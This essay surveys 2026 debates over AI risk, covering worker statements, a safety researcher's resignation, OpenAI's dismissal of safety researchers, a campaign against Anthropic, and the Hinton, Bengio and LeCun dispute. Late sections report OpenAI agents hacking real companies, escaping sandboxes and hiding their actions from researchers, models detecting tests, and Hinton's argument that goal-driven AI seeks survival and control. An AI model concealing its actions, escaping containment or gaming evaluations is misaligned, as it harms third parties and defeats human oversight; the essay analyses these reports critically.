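Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the danger. The statement opens by saying that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed". Soares, who went through it clause by clause, considered this a strange way to describe experts disagreeing over whether the chance of destroying civilisation was 2 per cent or 90 per cent. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

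He also disliked the phrase "address emerging risks", because readers might take it to mean recent hacking incidents while signatories might mean machines that take over the world. He thought security measures and oversight would be useless against a superintelligence that could improve itself. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Even so, he was glad the statement existed and assumed the companies' communications teams had fought over the wording.

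Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agreed that the opening was too weak and would have been more explicit about extinction. But he thought the organisers had found the best available trade-off between what the statement said and who would sign it, by asking only for preparation, using the word "pace" instead of "pause", and leaving the worst dangers unstated. He thought the ambiguity Soares complained about was deliberate, and that "stop" would have lost many signatories. Mowshowitz also defended a reference to existing work on monitoring model releases, which Soares saw as the companies protecting themselves. He thought it was meant to persuade the White House that it would only be extending a current policy.

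Mowshowitz is probably right that the milder wording attracted more signatures. Hardly any current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence when it came out, while more than 800 had signed the 2026 statement by the end of its first day. But nine months of rapid progress and an alarming incident separate the two, so the wording can't explain the whole difference. The number of signatures also doesn't settle Soares's other concern, since a legislator who reads the statement without the comments could easily miss how frightened some of its signatories are.

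### Who would profit from a slower pace?

Some critics dismissed the statement as a way to protect profits, since the leading companies would benefit if governments froze AI development while they were ahead. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI shared part of this worry. He called his signature a "conflicted endorsement" because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage.

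The suspicion is more specific when it comes to models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, Microsoft and other companies had published a letter defending such models. Willison counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Anthropic didn't sign it and warned in its own response that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A system for pacing AI would be hard to enforce if anyone could download a leading model and improve it, so such a system might lead to restrictions on open weights, which would help companies that sell access to closed models, such as Anthropic.

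But a real slowdown would be expensive for the same companies. Investors have paid for rapid growth, and many employees hold shares whose value depends on it, so the profit motive doesn't clearly favor either supporting or opposing a slowdown. A better reason for caution about the endorsements is that OpenAI and Anthropic could support work on ways to slow AI development while training new models as fast as before. Critics took this complaint further in the November 2026 statement against Anthropic.

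### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed the July statement as an Anthropic employee. On 8 September he resigned and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" and called on other employees to rethink their work. His posts had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

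Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before their shares vest, and Coxon left after four. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He gave up money he could have had by staying quiet for two more months, which makes his sincerity much easier to believe than that of someone who signs a statement their employer supports. He still owns OpenAI shares, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness seems unlikely to make them more valuable.

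His language was stronger than his evidence. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he was worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described models that detect when people are testing them, which makes the tests less informative.

Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). This is the gap between private and public opinion that Timur Kuran described. Two current colleagues supported Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it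 had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader, confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. Both had signed the July statement, which didn't mention extinction.

Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building, according to the blogger paddo. Paddo concluded that the two had always agreed on the facts but disagreed about what a person who accepts them should do.

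The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman was less impressed, and in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) he predicts that the episode could create an "intensely vocal and moralizing" movement modelled on climate activism. He argues that when systems improve parts of their own software under human direction, this doesn't show that they can keep improving without people. That is a fair objection to confident forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but a weaker one to the July request, because AI research could outpace oversight even if people still supplied some of the important ideas.

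### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shortly before the news broke on 1 October. All three had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they published a letter to the company's safety committees and advisers on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work as they used to.

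OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the non-profit it had brought in to investigate the July incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

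Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. The researchers' signatures in July are unlikely to have been the cause, because more than 300 of their colleagues had also signed and OpenAI had endorsed the text. The dispute is a borderline case under the terms that the 2024 signatories proposed. They wanted employees to be able to take concerns to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, a description that fits METR, but accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. If a company decides for itself what counts as sensitive, it can still punish employees for conversations that the 2024 letter was meant to protect.

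OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He said the main official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a brainstorming document with outside researchers. He also said the company told him that a memo he had written about security was the reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning.

Speaking out doesn't always end a career in AI. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed the 2024 letter after leaving OpenAI, were both working for Anthropic when they signed the 2026 statement, and Nanda was still at Google. But speaking out is riskier for a junior employee than for an experienced researcher whom competitors want to hire.

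### How governments responded

The signatories made their request when American AI policy was confusing. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting some advanced models and allowing others, with few published rules. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its models. The government was therefore already influencing when companies released models, but not how fast they developed new ones.

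State politicians responded more favorably than the White House did. On 3 September, five weeks after the employees' statement, Bores and colleagues asked the companies to negotiate a pace of development among themselves, much as Schulman had suggested. The Trump administration still opposed global governance of AI, and its narrow deal with China on AI incidents falls well short of a system for pacing development.

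In response to the dismissals, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's "model pause" in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 31 October 2026). They were in the minority and could not compel him to do either.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post had predicted that the July statement would fail because it was addressed to the wrong people. The reader argued that employees can pressure their managers, as OpenAI's staff did when they demanded Altman's return after the board removed him in 2023, but have no comparable power over a government. Another reader, who sometimes advises policymakers, thought such statements helped officials justify acting on a subject they didn't understand well. Mowshowitz urged employees to organise further, and soon, because he expected them to lose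 their leverage over the companies.

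## The November 2026 statement calling Anthropic unsafe

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of critics accused the company of speeding AI up, although it had endorsed its employees' July request for ways to slow AI down. Earlier statements mostly addressed governments or the whole industry. This one attacks a single company and doesn't call for a law, a pause or more research.

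*The MisAnthropic Statement* is three sentences long. The signatories write that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could "escape human control, yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". They say Anthropic excuses this attempt as serving the greater good.

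The statement's short introduction says Anthropic was chosen because, although its rivals are racing too, only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US and signed the statement, is harsher in *Anthropic delenda est*. She calls Anthropic "if not the most evil AI company, the most insidious", because it has popularised the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it.

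### Who organised it

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has described its role in the statement in two ways. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), it wrote that it "joined a rare coalition of prominent figures" in signing. Six days later, its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that CAIS had led the statement. The newsletter is more accurate. The contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS, and *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) names it as the organiser.

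The difference matters because CAIS has ties to Anthropic's competitor xAI, through Dan Hendrycks and CAIS's president. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and has since started another company, is among the first names on the list. Hendrycks's advisory role pays him almost nothing, and anyone can check most of the accusations against public documents. But readers who thought CAIS had merely joined would have had less reason to ask about these ties.

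The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its own text, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the same day. It quotes the signatories as wanting to "curb Anthropic's political influence", a phrase that doesn't appear in the published statement. FLI was probably quoting an earlier draft. If so, someone removed the statement's closest thing to a demand before publication, and anyone who had agreed to sign before that change had approved a slightly different text.

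### Racing towards self-improvement

Most of the evidence for the first accusation comes from Anthropic. FLI points out that in 2023 the company warned that using advanced AI in AI research could accelerate catastrophic risks. The same year, Anthropic promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" in an investor presentation that was leaked. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". A month later Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that its model Claude was writing over 90 per cent of the company's code.

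An amended version added that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz (2026) found this highly scary in *AI #193*. Companies have to tell investors about serious risks, so the sentence may be a legal precaution rather than a boast. But CAIS says Anthropic also presented self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

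These documents show that AI does a large and growing share of the work at Anthropic. They are weaker evidence that AI improves itself without people, who may still choose the experiments and judge the results. FLI goes further than its evidence when it writes, without citing a survey, that "experts agree" that pursuing self-improvement will rapidly create systems nobody can control.

Amodei had already answered many of these complaints in October, in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply. Calvin's evidence of a race included deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and Claude leading 26 per cent of AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business and said they predated his September call to slow down. Neither point explains why the company should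 continue them.

Amodei's main defence was the "race to the top", in which Anthropic hopes to make its competitors raise their standards by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He argued that such efforts are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". He therefore accepts much of what the signatories say about Anthropic's behaviour but thinks the benefits justify it. His argument supports staying close to the leaders more clearly than it supports reaching self-improving AI first, though Calvin also quoted Anthropic as saying "you can't do safety from second place".

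Nate Soares, who signed the statement, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026, posted as So8res) that he isn't sure it is always wrong to build dangerous technology more safely than a competitor. But he thinks anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He complains that Amodei changed the subject when a television interviewer asked him in September whether he believed AI could kill everyone.

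### The weakened pledges

Anthropic's best-known pledge was its Responsible Scaling Policy. As Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute summarised it, the company originally promised to stop building its models if it believed they were becoming too capable for it to control. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. FLI says it also removed important tripwires for recursive self-improvement, which are capability levels that would trigger a response.

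The argument for the change was that a company pausing alone would fall behind and do little to reduce the overall risk. In March, the Center for AI Safety called this a vicious cycle in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, in which looser commitments speed up AI development and so give every company a reason to loosen its commitments again. Both arguments can be right. A lone pause might achieve little, and withdrawing a promise to pause also makes it harder for others to believe the next promise.

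Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic needed the flexibility. In September the company said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Fortune, 2026). This is weaker than a promise to stop under conditions the company set in advance, because managers can decide at the time whether safety and speed are in tension.

Anthropic clearly weakened its pledges, but "quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which CNN covered that month. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected for a different reason. She thought the policy had been inadequate from the start because it focused on future catastrophes instead of harm from existing models, such as ordinary chatbot errors. In her view, Anthropic was only dropping a "veneer of safety".

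### Too much regulation or too little?

"Self-serving regulation" can refer to two opposite suspicions. Safety campaigners think Anthropic wants weak rules that would let it keep racing, while advocates of open models think it wants strict rules that would stop others from competing.

FLI, which makes the first complaint, says Anthropic refused to back SB 1047 until legislators had removed key provisions, and that experts criticised Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October. The draft would have replaced significant parts of state law. Calvin thought it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a bill already before Congress, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

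Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better. He also said the company had played a key role in SB 53 when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous, and had argued for a stronger version than California passed. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have had no reason to do that.

The second suspicion grew in July, around the companies' letter defending open-weight models, which Hugging Face, a host of such models, had signed. Critics thought Anthropic was lobbying privately for restrictions. According to The State of AI, Amodei replied that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". His denial doesn't cover lighter restrictions, which could also hurt companies that release open models.

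Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the idea that AI companies invented their warnings to keep out competitors. He points out that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a strong reply to the charge of insincerity, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's proposals are good for anyone else. It also makes the first accusation more serious, because someone who truly expects a catastrophe has less excuse for racing towards one.

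### The pursuit of power

The last accusation is mainly about motives. Hendrycks warned about any company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". On this account, Anthropic's leaders could sincerely believe that the world is safer if they win, and keep finding reasons to gain more money, computing power and political influence.

Amodei replied by listing things Anthropic had done at a commercial cost. It had delayed a powerful model called Mythos, added very strict filters against biological weapons, refused to sell to companies based in China, and contributed 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were substantial. But Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each one, so they can't settle a dispute about motives.

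A better test is whether anyone could stop Anthropic's leaders if they were wrong. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays claims that the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some directors, are weak, opaque and influenced by investors. The MisAnthropic signatories don't discuss how anyone should supervise the company, although their complaint about power depends on that question.

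### A coalition with incompatible aims

The list had 92 names at its launch. Soares and Max Tegmark want companies to stop developing more powerful AI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement under the name Beff Jezos, wants them to develop it as fast as possible. Another accelerationist, George Hotz, runs a company that makes computers for AI.

Soares and Verdon could both sign the statement because its first sentence contrasts Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI with the company's behaviour. A signatory has to accept that Anthropic is being inconsistent, but doesn't have to believe that self-improving AI is dangerous. Soares thinks the warning is true and the race is therefore reckless. Verdon can treat the warning as an excuse for Anthropic to control a technology he wants everyone to have.

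Accelerationists can most easily accept the last sentence, on power. The word "reckless", which they might have been expected to resist, describes Anthropic's pursuit of power rather than the speed of its research. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, has an obvious interest in the phrase about self-serving regulation. The attack on "safety branding" would have been enough for Gary Marcus, who did not sign the extinction statement but has long accused AI companies of exaggeration. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who argued for years that fears of AI wiping out humanity were misplaced, could agree with the same phrase.

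These are inferences from the signatories' known views, since the website doesn't list their reasons. Tegmark did give his, calling Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" and asking investors to consider whether their return was worth risking the lives of people they love. Anthony Aguirre, also of FLI, wanted Anthropic to immediately stop pursuing self-improvement and push for laws forcing its competitors to stop too. Verdon and Hotz would presumably oppose such laws.

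Safety campaigners may also have signed to show publicly that they don't work for Anthropic. In September, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) described online attacks on people who warn about AI, including claims that they were helping OpenAI and Anthropic to entrench their power. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group The Midas Project, signed the statement two months later.

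The list also includes novelists, the head of the Authors Guild, about a dozen mathematicians and two Nobel laureates, one in economics and one in physics. The coalition is unusually broad for such a harshly worded text. Organisers usually widen a coalition by asking for less, and here they asked for almost nothing beyond disapproval of one company.

### Who didn't sign

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell weren't on the list of signatories at its launch. Lawrence Lessig, who had joined them in supporting SB 1047, was on it. So were Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of Russell's research centre, and two researchers from Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Bengio may have found it awkward to attack one company because he chairs an international report that Anthropic helps to review, but this is a guess. CAIS may not have asked any of the three.

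None of the 92 listed a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, whereas more than 500 Anthropic employees had signed the July statement by the end of its first day. Few people will publicly call their own employer unsafe the day before its shares start trading. FLI may also have made employees more cautious by ending its evidence against Anthropic with Evan Hubinger's public estimate of the risk of extinction. Other employees will have noticed that critics can use what they say openly against the company.

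Hendrycks has said that some AI safety groups agreed with the statement in private but refused to sign because they feared damaging relationships or losing funding. This is plausible because evaluators depend on companies for access to models, and some of the field's main donors have invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested.

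CAIS had less to lose, because Open Philanthropy had made its last grant to the center in 2023. But Tallinn sits on the boards of both CAIS and FLI, which criticised Anthropic anyway, so a tie to an investor doesn't always keep an organisation quiet. Groups may also have declined to sign because they disagreed with the statement. The evaluator METR, for example, had recently questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the current risk was low. Outsiders can't tell how common each reason was unless the groups explain their decisions.

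### The share sale and the politicians

About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 had signed by 24 November. Most of the later signatories probably used the public form.

Anthropic's share sale went ahead on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Hiscott and Hendrycks call it the largest initial public offering ever. Banks normally collect orders over days or weeks and set the price just before trading begins, so a statement published the day before had little chance of changing the outcome and was much more likely to attract publicity. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that protesters also planned to gather at Anthropic on the day of the sale.

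Politicians had reasons to act that didn't depend on the statement. Before the sale, the British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence, writing that governments must step in whether the warnings reflected real danger or "marketing hype", as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported. No lawmaker is known to have changed position because of the MisAnthropic Statement.

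Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei published another essay on slowing AI two weeks after the statement, listing five things legislation should include and some steps Anthropic had taken on its own. But he had begun campaigning for a slowdown in September, and by late November he was also responding to a separate accusation that Anthropic planned to hand over power to AI systems. The essay is therefore weak evidence that the signatories influenced him.

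## Why Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies nearly all current AI. In 2015 all three signed a mild letter on research priorities. Hinton and Bengio now think AI could wipe out humanity, but LeCun isn't worried about that "at all", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The headline is slightly inaccurate, because LeCun's "zero concerns" in the interview referred to recent incidents in which AI agents hacked real companies.

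### How Hinton and Bengio came to worry

Hinton's alarm began when a chatbot correctly explained why a joke he had made up was funny (Fortune, 2024). He took this as a sign that language models understand what they process. He had also come to think that digital networks learn in a way brains can't match. Thousands of copies of a model can each study different data and then merge what they have learned, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly in words. He left Google in 2023 after ten years and began campaigning.

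In July 2025 Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years was not an unreasonable estimate, according to Benčić's *Čuveni nobelovac* (2026). 凤凰网's account of the interview, *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), adds that he thought it would be silly to say 1 per cent, but also that nobody knows how to produce a sensible number. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be ten or less.

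A constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 10 per cent over ten years and 18 per cent over twenty. Hinton's two figures therefore imply nearly the same yearly risk, although extinction is a narrower outcome than catastrophic harm. His percentages are better read as a sign of how seriously he takes the danger than as the result of a calculation.

Bengio explained his change of mind in blog posts in 2023. He had known the arguments about AI risk for years, from students and from Stuart Russell's book, but had not taken them very seriously because he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. ChatGPT convinced him that it might arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. He also wrote that it is painful to accept that your life's work could be harmful, and that this makes researchers, himself included, look for reasons to dismiss the danger. He was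 still warning of the danger in November 2026, as CBS News reported in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build what he calls a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. It could supervise AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. But anyone with a very good predictor can ask it which action would best achieve some goal and then take that action. The design therefore reduces the danger from the system itself more than the danger from its users.

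### What LeCun thinks instead

LeCun hasn't had a comparable change of mind. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. A Korean journalist reported that in Seoul on 12 October 2026 he argued that present systems aren't clever enough to control humanity, that developers can adjust language models so they don't give dangerous answers, and that AI improves gradually, in many areas, so no all-powerful machine will appear overnight (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

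LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is working on "world models". A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, whereas a world model would predict, in simplified form, how a situation will change if the system takes a certain action. The system could then compare plans and choose the one that best meets its objective. LeCun wants robots to use such models to do tasks they weren't trained for. In a 2022 paper, he proposed building in some of the objectives permanently so that the system couldn't learn to bypass them.

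Bengio would build AI without goals, while LeCun would keep the goals and add fixed limits. Hinton has suggested giving AI a "maternal instinct", because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Fortune (2025)), but he has not explained how to train this instinct.

### Are language models a dead end?

At Davos in January 2026, LeCun said that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence and that a completely different approach was needed (Fortune, 2026). He told Handelsblatt that he doesn't see the systems as dangerous because he doesn't consider them intelligent (*The entire industry is digging the same trench*).

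By October LeCun was making a large exception for mathematics and software development. In other fields, he said in Seoul, AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. Both are among the main skills that AI research requires, and Anthropic already relies on Claude for most of its coding. Even if LeCun is right that language models can't become as intelligent as people, they might help researchers build AI that can, so he could still be wrong to feel safe.

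LeCun can still argue that AI only reproduces existing knowledge outside mathematics and software, so other sciences are a better test of his claim. In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) gives this discovery as an example of AI's promise. If such discoveries become common, LeCun's claim will be harder to defend.

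In 2024 LeCun wrote on X that before anyone urgently works out how to control AI much smarter than people, they need at least a hint of a design for one smarter than a house cat. He meant a system that understands the physical world. That sort of progress would impress him, but achievements in mathematics don't meet his standard. Hinton and Bengio would presumably have good reason to push their forecasts back if progress stalled for several years despite much larger investment. Progress did not stall in 2026, and *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Hinton now thinks recursive self-improvement is close.

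### Goals that nobody gave the machine

LeCun has long argued that the desire to dominate others evolved in social animals and is not a consequence of intelligence, so a machine will lack it unless somebody builds it in.

Hinton's argument doesn't depend on AI having such an urge. He argues that a system with a goal will work out subgoals, and that some of these, such as continuing to exist and gaining more control, are useful for almost any purpose. He gives the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A much smarter one would realise that the request was meant to make the world better for people, but he thinks it might still take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

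LeCun's and Hinton's accounts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents show how close their arguments are. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini. Hinton agrees that today's systems mainly pursue whatever goal they are given, and that is what frightens him. But he also said that the agents, which had been told to find out how to exploit a software flaw, worked together and conspired to hide what they were doing from the researchers.

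If nobody told the agents to conceal anything, their concealment was a subgoal of the kind Hinton describes, and LeCun's "exactly" is too strong. But the concealment wouldn't show that they wanted anything beyond finishing the task. Agents that repeatedly kept themselves running or gathered resources after completing their work would be stronger evidence against LeCun. Hinton would feel safer with a system that becomes more intelligent while its "main concern is our well-being". Good behaviour during tests wouldn't establish that a system has this concern, since models can sometimes tell when people are testing them.

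### Can engineers fix the faults in time?

LeCun called the attacks "totally preventable" and said OpenAI's sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, were "leaky and horribly designed". In Seoul, he added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also blamed OpenAI's management for the attacks.

Events this autumn have weakened this part of LeCun's case. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed more hacks by its agents, some of them after it had added safeguards in response to the July attack. LeCun can answer that these were poor repairs by people who don't understand cybersecurity, and an OpenAI safety researcher has complained about much the same weakness. Poor security at one company doesn't prove that good security is impossible, but an error that a better team would have avoided is still dangerous,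 because society has to rely on the engineers who build these systems. An escape from a sandbox that independent experts had judged sound would count more heavily against LeCun. Several generations of increasingly capable agents without an escape should reassure Hinton and Bengio.

The jet comparison also works only if engineers can learn from accidents. Aviation became safe partly because investigators examined each crash and manufacturers changed their designs. Hinton and Bengio fear an accident that would leave nobody alive to investigate it. LeCun's method could work if smaller disasters come first and companies and governments respond quickly enough. Hinton has warned of such a disaster, an AI "Chernobyl" terrible enough to force a response but not to end humanity.

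They disagree less about remedies than about the danger. LeCun accepts that AI needs safety standards. Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration checks medicines, and says regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. But in November Kennedy placed Hinton firmly among those who want to slow AI down, a position LeCun had argued against in Seoul.

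### Who gains from alarm?

LeCun has offered several explanations for why the heads of AI companies warn about their own products. While still at Meta, he wrote on Threads that Dario Amodei must be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" to keep building a technology he considered so dangerous, or else have a huge superiority complex, The Decoder reported. In May 2026, while disputing forecasts of job losses, he said that chief executives have a "vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). In October he told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

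These explanations conflict. If the warnings are terrible marketing, a wish to sell more products doesn't explain them. LeCun now attributes the warnings more to sincere error. He calls Amodei "deluded" and blames "paranoia" inside the companies on effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction. Amodei denies belonging to the movement (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). AI company staff have reportedly sought counselling because of their fears, which is consistent with LeCun's account but equally consistent with the staff having correctly understood a real danger.

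Little of this applies to Hinton and Bengio, who don't run AI companies. In 2023 LeCun accused them of giving ammunition to companies that were lobbying against open AI research, but that accusation doesn't imply they were dishonest. Hinton told Kennedy that it was good Anthropic warned of the dangers, but he wasn't convinced that the company should press on in case China gets there first.

### A quarrel in public

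Bengio and LeCun debated the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat at the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Max Tegmark joined Bengio in supporting it, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, joined LeCun in opposing it. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67 per cent before the debate to 64 per cent afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won because the debate's rules award victory to the side that gains ground. A shift of three points among people who chose to attend is weak evidence of which side had the better arguments.

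Most of the dispute takes place in interviews and on social media, where short insults spread further than technical arguments. Hinton and Bengio also sign joint warnings, while LeCun usually refuses or signs a statement in response. In November 2023 Hinton wrote on X that by treating the risk as minuscule, LeCun was giving great weight to his own opinion and hardly any to those of equally qualified experts. On jobs, LeCun has told people to rely on other experts. "Don't listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic," he wrote in an April 2026 reply about Amodei, quoted in Business Today (2026). He referred readers to economists instead, but there is no equally established profession to consult on extinction.

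### Does employment explain the positions?

The split roughly follows who employed them, though that may not explain it. LeCun spent twelve years at Meta, which had reason to oppose strict rules. Hinton started warning the public when he left Google, and Bengio has been a professor at the University of Montreal since 1993.

LeCun's departure from Meta at the end of 2025 is a useful test of whether his job there was why he held his opinions so firmly. If it was, they should have softened after he left. Instead, in 2026 he called Amodei "deluded", the same word he had used on Threads as Meta's chief scientist. The test is imperfect because Meta and his new company, AMI Labs, planned a partnership, although Meta would not invest (Fortune, 2025). LeCun, who is now executive chairman of AMI Labs as well as a professor at New York University (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*), also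 has a new interest in language models being a dead end, since his company would then look like a much better investment. But he already believed they were, and he left Meta partly for that reason, as Meta was moving further towards them (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

Hinton's job seems to have affected when he spoke more than what he thought. By his own account, he became alarmed while still at Google, and leaving let him say so without worrying about the company. Bengio changed his mind while staying with the same employer. Two years later he founded LawZero with money from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, so he too now leads an organisation whose purpose depends on his being right about the risk.

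All three men held their opinions before they took their new jobs. Employment may still have influenced them in less visible ways, through the colleagues they talked to every day or the projects they had reason to hope would succeed. But in 2015 they all signed the same letter, although Hinton worked for Google, LeCun for Facebook and Bengio for a university.

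## How opinion on risk is distributed among AI researchers

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have publicly taken sides on AI risk, but most of the field's tens of thousands of researchers never have. Several groups have surveyed researchers to find out what the wider field thinks. Unlike most organisers of open letters, survey teams usually publish how many people they approached, so readers can see how many didn't answer.

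### The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. In October 2023, a team from the research group AI Impacts and the universities of Bonn and Oxford emailed about 18,500 working addresses, offering $50 for a questionnaire that took around 16 minutes. They got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. Open Philanthropy, the early backer of the Center for AI Safety, paid for the survey.

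The team gave most questions to a random subset of the sample to keep the questionnaire short. One group of 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent.

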